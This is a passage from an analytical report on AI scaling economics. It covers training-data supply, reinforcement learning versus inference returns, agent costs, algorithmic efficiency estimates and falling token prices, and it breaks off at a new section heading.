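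Licensed text is better but scarcer. By 2024 OpenAI had signed agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media, among others. Epoch AI thought copyright would do little to reduce the total volume of training data but could make books and reputable news harder to use, so licensing a newspaper archive improves the quality of training data more than it increases the quantity. Paying people to write new text would hardly increase the quantity either. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

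Images and video could add to the supply of training data, but the amount depends on how many tokens each image counts as. Some models used 1,024 tokens per image, while the most efficient methods needed the equivalent of about 22 text tokens. Using the lower figure, Epoch AI estimated that the internet's images and video would add about 400 trillion tokens. It thought visual data might triple the total supply, which would allow training runs about ten times larger. Villalobos and colleagues, however, concluded that the stock of images and video was too small to prevent a shortage. Neither group could establish how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video.

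Synthetic data, which AI models generate, has no fixed limit. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But when researchers trained models repeatedly on the output of other models, the resulting text became more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduced the problem. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can generate many attempts and keep only the correct ones.

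Epoch AI estimated how much compute synthetic data might require if the quality problem were solved. A developer could have an existing model reason step by step, which takes ten times as much compute per answer but raises the quality to about that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating a full dataset this way would take about as much compute as training the new model on it, so the total would double. At 5x growth a year, compute doubles in about five months. This increase is small compared with the losses in the fixed-text table, but in 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for a full pretraining run at the frontier.

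Developers now spend some of their research compute on generating training data, as Denain and Wu noted, so they evidently find it worth paying for. Outsiders can't easily judge how far generated data can replace human text in pretraining, because developers publish little about what their models train on.

### Whether pretraining has stalled

The case for a stall is based mostly on what developers have done. Training compute for most of the best models grew slowly after GPT-4. Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute but gained no clear lead, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 did.

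These facts show that developers slowed the growth of pretraining, not that pretraining stopped working. GPT-4.5 is the most informative case, because OpenAI discontinued it even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws implied. The training done after pretraining had become a cheaper way to improve a model, so spending more on pretraining looked worse by comparison, even if each dollar bought as much improvement as before.

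Running costs were another reason not to build larger models. In a balanced run, ten times the compute makes a model about 3.2 times larger, and each token then takes about 3.2 times as much compute to generate. A company with hundreds of millions of users pays for that extra compute with every answer, so it can reasonably prefer a smaller model trained on more text, even if the larger one has a lower loss.

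Published experiments from 2025 and 2026 give no sign that the scaling laws have broken down. The formula in *Skaling* accounts for 99.8% of the variation in loss across one set of training runs. But such experiments use models far smaller than those at the frontier, so they cannot rule out weaker returns there. A shortage of good text is the most plausible cause of weaker returns, and the formula suggests that returns would then fall gradually over several years.

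The claim that pretraining has stalled is therefore correct about investment up to 2025 but unproven about returns. The best test would be a training run well above Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a published loss that outsiders could compare with the predicted loss. Unless companies publish these results, a decline in returns could go unnoticed outside the leading companies for some time.

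## Returns from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

By 2025, developers had found two ways to improve a model that were cheaper than a larger pretraining run. One was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the other was letting the finished model reason for longer and make more attempts at each problem. Both brought large gains quickly, partly because developers had spent little on them before.

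### How the two methods work

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, for example by writing 16 solutions to a mathematics problem. A program marks each attempt right (1) or wrong (0), and the training procedure compares each mark with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 get the same mark, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

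A finished model can also use more compute without further training. It can write out more reasoning before it answers, or it can make several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. This helps only if a person or program can tell which attempt is right.

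A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Suppose the developer could get the same improvement either by spending $100 million more on training or by tripling the length of each answer, which raises the cost per answer from 1 cent to 3 cents. Training is cheaper if the model will give more than 5 billion answers ($100 million / $0.02). A service with hundreds of millions of users can reach that number within weeks. Longer reasoning is cheaper for a difficult task that rarely comes up.

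### Ord's comparison of the two curves

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives much poorer returns than longer reasoning. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. They show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, as the compute used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning grows about 100-fold. The original charts had no numbers on the compute axis, but a later version with relative numbers confirmed the range.

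| Compute that grew 100x | Accuracy on AIME | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | about 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |

The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. As a formula, Ord's rule is:

**equivalent rise in inference compute = √(rise in reinforcement learning compute)**

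Matching the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute therefore takes roughly a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and matching the gain from a hundredfold increase takes roughly a 10,000-fold increase. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, going from 20% to 80% would take about a 4,300-fold increase.

Ord checked the rule against a training curve that OpenAI showed when it launched o3, the successor to o1. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much compute, which is somewhat closer to Ord's figure.

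He then compared how many tokens different models needed to reach the same score. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of programming and science. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI has not published how much GPT-5 had.

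The estimate rests entirely on one pair of charts, one training curve and two comparisons between models. All the data come from OpenAI and describe models from 2024 and 2025, and both training curves cover only competition mathematics. Ord argues that other companies' models were about as good as OpenAI's, so none of those companies can have had much better returns. This is a weak check, because a company could match OpenAI's models with a better pretrained model and less reinforcement learning.

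Ord also makes what he calls an educated guess about how much more reinforcement learning would match the gain from a full GPT generation, meaning a 100-fold rise in pretraining compute. Two older estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that a 100-fold rise in training compute helps as much as a 1,000-fold rise in inference compute. Ord's rule implies that matching this gain would take a millionfold rise in reinforcement learning compute. Errors in each step multiply, so the millionfold estimate is much less certain than the 10,000-fold one.

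Poor returns are plausible because reinforcement learning gives the model little feedback. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

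### Why the cheap gains end

Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first, because it made up such a small part of the total. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Each further tenfold increase adds more to the total training bill:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Rise in total training compute |
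|---|---|
| From 0.01x to 0.1x | 1.1x |
| From 0.1x to 1x | 1.8x |
| From 1x to 10x | 5.5x |
| From 10x to 100x | 9.2x |

By Ord's rule, each of these tenfold increases brings the same benefit as reasoning about three times longer. The first increase adds almost nothing to the total cost of training, but the last multiplies it by more than nine.

A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and in November 2025 he expected that reinforcement learning compute could still be scaled up cheaply by one or two more factors of ten. The October version of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), allowed for only one.

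This part of his argument does not depend on the exact exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven months after it announced o1, and reinforcement learning compute grew about tenfold between the two models. If total training compute grows 5x a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months, and at 2.5x it takes two and a half years. Gains from extra reinforcement learning would therefore come less than half as fast as they did between o1 and o3, even if each tenfold increase remained as useful as before.

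### Better training methods and their ceilings

Better methods could change the returns that Ord read from OpenAI's charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared training methods in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on problems held back from the same collection. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

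**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)**

- *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute *C*, and *R₀* is the share at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute.
- *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

As an invented example, take a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and *B* equal to 1:

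| Compute, relative to C_mid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1x | 24% |
| 1x | 40% |
| 10x | 56% |
| 100x | 60% |

Each of the first two tenfold increases adds about 16 points, but the third adds only 3. Someone who saw only the first three rows would probably expect steady gains to continue. Ord also presumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of a larger S-curve.

The performance ceiling depends on the training method. In one test, Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. Other changes mostly helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. Some methods that looked better in small experiments fell behind in longer ones, so a developer that runs only small experiments can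 choose a worse method.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This is a good test of the formula, but it covers only a doubling of compute. The run was also small, using well under 1% of Grok 4's training compute even on chips several times faster than an H100.

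Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter article replying to Ord, points out that ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, a widely used method. If OpenAI had doubled the slope of its own curve, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's 10,000x would shrink to 100x. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good its methods were in 2024 or how much they have improved since. The article suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of training costs.

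Later experiments give mixed evidence on how soon the curve flattens. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and, in a separate run, on mathematics and programming. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed close to the straight line, but the mixed run levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its results.

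Two developers report longer periods of steady gains. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1's gains followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale over thousands of training steps. Meta reports the same pattern for Muse Spark on training tasks, along with smooth gains on tasks the model had not trained on. These results are the companies' accounts of their own products. They are evidence against an early ceiling, though each equal gain takes more training than the last.

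It is less certain how far the gains spread beyond the training tasks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with other mathematics but had a negligible effect elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues found that training could help or harm performance in other subjects, depending on the model and the training tasks. A developer may therefore have to pay for reinforcement learning separately in each field it cares about, and some fields have few tasks that a computer can mark.

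Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not have solved with more attempts. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Training can make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, or help it find solutions it would otherwise rarely find.

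Pretraining still affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found in small experiments with puzzles that more pretraining gave models a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Ord's rule compares reinforcement learning with inference for a given model, so it doesn't account for the benefit of starting with a larger pretrained model.

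### What agents cost per hour

Models also use longer reasoning to complete longer tasks, so a rising time horizon may partly reflect rising spending. Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for evidence of this in data from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a skilled human would need. If a task takes a human two hours and the agent's compute costs $20, the agent costs $10 an hour, however long it runs.

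METR's total spending on each model could not answer the question, because METR keeps running a model until more compute stops helping, and sometimes well past that point. Ord used a METR chart from the release of GPT-5 instead, which shows how the time horizon of each model grows with spending. He marked two points on each curve:

- At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, spending has to grow faster than the length of the task.
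- At the "saturation point", spending 10% more extends the time horizon by only about 1%, so the curve is almost flat.

Even the lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits:

| Model (2025) | Cheaper point on the curve | Near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
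| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour (45-minute tasks) | $120 an hour (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour (1.5-hour tasks) |

For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times longer cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. At its limit, o3 cost about $525 per task and failed half the time, so each success cost about $1,050. A human would have cost $180.

Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further behind the trend in time horizons.

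The evidence for a trend is weaker than the evidence that each model becomes expensive near its limit. Any method with diminishing returns costs more per hour as it approaches its limit, even if newer models are cheaper overall, so a trend has to come from comparing models. Ord had only a few to compare, and he describes the correlation as weak but clear. He did not plot costs against release dates or calculate a trend line. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, and Ord suspects that these estimates were too high, perhaps by several times.

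### How long the high costs last

Ord's figures describe models that were the best available at their release, and the cost of reaching the same level falls quickly afterwards. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives an example from FrontierMath, its test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

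The article estimates that the cost of a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would then cost between $5,000 and $10,000 a year later, and between $500 and $2,000 after two years. Developers achieve this with more concise reasoning, better software and chips, and smaller models that learn from larger ones.

At these rates, the high cost of a new ability would delay its wide use but not prevent it. If o3's cost had to fall from $350 an hour to $12, a tenth of the human rate, the drop would take about a year and a half at 10x a year and about two years at 5x. The wait would be shorter for employers willing to pay more than $12, or if METR's estimate for o3 was too high.

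The article also gives reasons why the fall in costs could slow. Very small models may never handle long and varied tasks well, however they are trained. Models trained to imitate larger ones seem to be more brittle. They also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so costs may have fallen less for real work than benchmark results suggest.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, even as the price of any given score fell fast. Epoch AI expects access to frontier abilities to become more expensive if compute runs short, but it also expects smaller, cheaper models to soon match today's best. A forecast of the best available performance therefore has to account for how much someone will pay for it when it first becomes possible.

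Epoch AI's article accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task, extra inference is often a more efficient use of compute than extra reinforcement learning. It also agrees that reinforcement learning helps with new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful, so the first users of a new ability may face large bills. It disagrees mainly about how long those bills will stay large and whether better training has already improved the returns.

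### The price of solving open problems

A recent mathematics test shows how expensive it can be to run frontier models and why someone might still pay for it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had resolved by August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300.

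A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, in attempts that cost $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Astra's 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total resolved to five. They spent over $220,000 across all attempts, or more than $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

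Individual successes were far cheaper, at $47 to $1,384 each. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never resolved. All the runs together cost about 11 times as much as the first run and resolved 2.5 times as many conjectures. This comparison is an imperfect measure of returns because some of the extra attempts were at conjectures that Astra had already resolved.

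Companies' own cost figures are hard to interpret because a success costs far less than the whole search. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to solve ten other problems would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, but it is unclear from the statement whether the figure includes failed attempts. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) list, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

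Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem. It would pay for about 83 hours of work at the $120 hourly rate in Ord's study, and mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades. One conjecture that Astra disproved dates from 1931. A proof needs to be found only once, so the inference cost is paid only once, much like the cost of training.

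Mathematics is also unusually favourable because a computer can reject a wrong proof at almost no cost. When an agent fails at ordinary office work, someone may need hours to find the mistake, and an unnoticed mistake can cost more than the task was worth. Compute is then only part of the cost of using the agent, and a longer or repeated attempt is worth buying only if it saves more in checking and corrections than it costs.

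## Algorithmic efficiency and the price of a given capability

The cost of a task falls quickly once some model can do it, partly because of better chips and partly because of gains in algorithmic efficiency. To measure these gains, researchers find how much compute an old and a new method need for the same performance, then take the ratio:

**efficiency gain = compute with the old method / compute with the new method**

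If a 2023 method took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some test score and a 2025 method took 10²⁴, algorithmic efficiency rose 10x in two years, or about 3.2x a year.

Developers rarely publish such clean pairs, so most estimates come from comparing many released models. An opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter describes two ways to do this. One is to pick a level of capability, plot the training compute of the models that reached it against their release dates, and read the rate from the slope. The other is to fit a formula to all the models for how performance depends on compute and release date, which uses more data but needs more assumptions. A single comparison can also give a rough figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

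### Why the estimates disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the algorithmic efficiency of pretraining grew about 3x a year up to 2023. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from late 2025, gives 6x a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a median of 16x across several levels of capability and expected about 20x for the following year, a third of the figure in the title. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x in 2025, according to the blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

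| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | 1.5–64x (95%) | 25 months |
| Amodei | 4x | none given | 20 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2–50x (95%) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, best guess | 10x | 2–50x (80%) | 12 months |
| MIRI, expectation for catching up | 20x | 2–200x (80%) | 9 months |

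The ranges are so wide that the estimates barely contradict each other. Some extreme results come from only two or three models, which can give a misleading rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year, which is clearly not a real rate of progress.

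Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the level of performance used as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed that Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold, depending on whether the target score was easy or difficult. An easy target makes progress look slower, because early models could reach it with only a little more compute than later ones.

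Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can bias the estimate in either direction. The estimate is too high if the developers with the best methods use the least compute, because part of the difference between developers is then counted as progress over time, and too low if those developers use the most compute. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

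Most of the estimates also miss much of the improvement in later training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Other problems bias the estimates upward. Developers may train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work, and newer models often reason for longer, so higher inference compute offsets some of the savings in training compute. The newsletter's best guess of 10x is meant to cover all stages of training. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than a severalfold improvement each year.

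### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figure describes catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. It does not measure how much new methods improve the best models.

Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 33-fold saving excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so on its own it can't give the leading developer a model better than its best existing one.

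Using a catch-up rate to forecast the frontier would therefore greatly exaggerate progress. In the earlier example of fast spending growth, assuming efficiency gains of 20x a year instead of 3x would raise forecast growth in effective compute from about 12x a year to 78x. Estimates of 3x to 6x are safer for forecasting the frontier, although they are also based partly on models that were catching up.

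### How much of the gain appears only at large scale

Whether efficiency will keep growing depends on where the past gains came from. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by testing individual innovations.

They took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. These components included the way it tracks word order, the steps that keep its internal numbers in a stable range, and the optimiser, which calculates each change to the parameters. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than 2x. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from an LSTM, an earlier type of network, they improved it by only 7.9x. Multiplying the individual gains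 gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, because its reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 on compute, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. The effect of this difference follows in three steps:

1. Suppose a Transformer and an LSTM have the same loss, and the Transformer then gets 10 times more compute. Its reducible loss falls to 10^(−0.093), or 81% of what it was.
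2. To match this, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more compute.
3. The Transformer's efficiency advantage has therefore grown by 24/10, or 2.4x, without any new invention.

At the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives an extrapolated efficiency gain of 352x. The change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' gives another 3.7x, which also depends on scale. All the other changes together give only 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times larger, perhaps because of better data or other improvements that the experiments left out.

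Small developers gained far less from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20x at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 32x from a decade of better hardware. Hernandez and Brown cite a similar pattern in older fields such as computer chess and Go, where better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

The choice of baseline can also create apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models with the same mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The series' efficiency grows by 63% each year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers.

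If most efficiency gains depend on scale, they would slow sharply once compute stopped growing. A developer that stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP from 2012 to 2023 would have gained about 1.3x a year instead of 2.1x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would bring limited gains until compute caught up.

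The experiments behind this account used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 2023 models. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated total of 3,360x falls to 485x if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860x if it is 25% larger.

Better data is the main rival explanation. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. Efficiency growth of 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain between them, which design changes alone seem unlikely to explain. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, synthetic data and tasks made for training. Capabilities have also improved at times when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

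If data is the main source of efficiency gains, efficiency could keep improving on a fixed amount of compute, at least for a while. Both explanations may be partly right, and nobody has published experiments that separate them at frontier scale. The 1.3x figure is therefore best treated as a pessimistic case.

### What happens to prices

Prices also indicate efficiency, although they reflect chip costs, competition and discounts too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median list price of a million tokens, across models of very different quality, fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Epoch AI finds that inference costs for a fixed level of performance have fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level. The price data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

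A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill, because reasoning models write many more tokens for each task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that each model used on a whole benchmark. For models that offered the best performance for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by roughly 5x to 10x a year:

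| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3x | 2.4–11.5x |
| Practice papers for AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3–25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7x | 0.7–32.2x |

The range for SWE-bench Verified includes the possibility that costs did not fall at all.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any cloud company can offer these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their cost on GPQA-Diamond fell 4.6x a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4x of this, which leaves about 3.2x for algorithms. This is close to Ho and colleagues' 3x, but it measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

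Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of tokens falls tenfold but a new record score takes 100 times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, progress was about half as fast on GPQA-Diamond, but the difference was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

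Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices fell much more slowly across the wider market. An index that follows the same models from month to month fell only 7% a year, because companies rarely change a model's price after its release. They usually offer better value by releasing a more capable model at a similar price. Zhu therefore used benchmark scores to hold capability constant, and found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable methods give falls of 29% to 59%.

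Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it covers all models on sale, while most other studies follow the cheapest model at each capability level. The period it covers also matters, because the index fell in 2025 but not in the first seven months of 2026. A rise in rental prices for AI chips in early 2026 may have helped keep token prices up.

It is unclear whether completed tasks became cheaper in Zhu's data. Three versions of the calculation, which start in different months, give conflicting results:

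| Start of the series (all end in July 2026) | Change in price per task, per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 326% rise |
| September 2025 | 120% rise | 15% fall to 475% rise |
| March 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |

None of these results shows a clear rise or fall, and Zhu has withdrawn an earlier finding about the price per task. The main weakness is that the number of tokens per task comes from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu also cites an Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that result, so they can't be used to test it.

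### Whether cheaper models catch up

If each further multiple of compute removes less loss, developers with small budgets might eventually come close to the leaders. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument with a simple model. Two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One keeps the same budget, while the other spends about 3.6x more each year. Both benefit equally from chips that become 1.4x more cost-effective each year and algorithms that become 2.8x more efficient. With *C* as effective compute, the gap between their losses is:

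**gap = 1,070 × (C_small^(−0.155) − C_large^(−0.155))**

| Years | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years. By year ten, the larger developer spends over 300,000 times as much but has little reducible loss left, while the smaller one is still improving.

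This result depends on both developers gaining equally from better algorithms, which is doubtful if the gains depend on scale. If the small developer's algorithms improved only 1.3x a year, the gap after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.09.

Whether models converge also depends on the measure. Loss has a floor, so models that keep improving must eventually converge on it, but the amount of useful work a company can do has no such limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies this argument to inference and finds that spending ever more compute on a single task eventually stops improving a model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons. But a company with ten times the inference budget could instead do ten times as many tasks, and that advantage does not shrink.

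Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They expect convergence because models are all approaching the same limit in predicting human text, but newer training methods can teach skills that go beyond that text.

The lag of open-weight models somewhat supports the idea of catching up. A 2024 study cited in *The Price of Progress* found that they were about a year behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson put the lag at four months, according to Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*. The two studies may have measured the lag differently.

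A short lag shows that capabilities spread quickly, but compute may still matter. Some developers of open models have large budgets, and they can also learn from the output of closed models. A four-month lag is still a substantial gap in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that frontier models gained 0.55 points a year on its scale, and estimated how points translate into time horizons. Those figures imply that the best closed models could complete tasks about twice as long as the best open ones could. If the lag stayed at four months, this ratio would stay the same, but the difference in hours would keep growing.

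Comparing models with similar budgets is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were converging with the best models overall. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so some convergence is inevitable as the best models approach that limit. When they instead compared models with similar numbers of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing.

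*The Price of Progress* also reports different trends for different tasks. On the AIME practice papers, models that cost $0.10 to test reached about the same score as $1 models had three months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, progress levelled off for models below a fixed cost, while the best models kept improving. As of November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and medium cost on that test were open, but the highest scores came mainly from closed models.

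## Whether benchmark gains are slowing

Published measures of AI capability show little sign of a slowdown through November 2026. The broadest index has risen steadily since 2024, almost twice as fast as it did before then, and the length of software tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially. Gains in reliability and on real research work look weaker. Arguments that returns are shrinking often rely on scores from single tests, which can flatten even when models keep improving.

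### How a test can mislead

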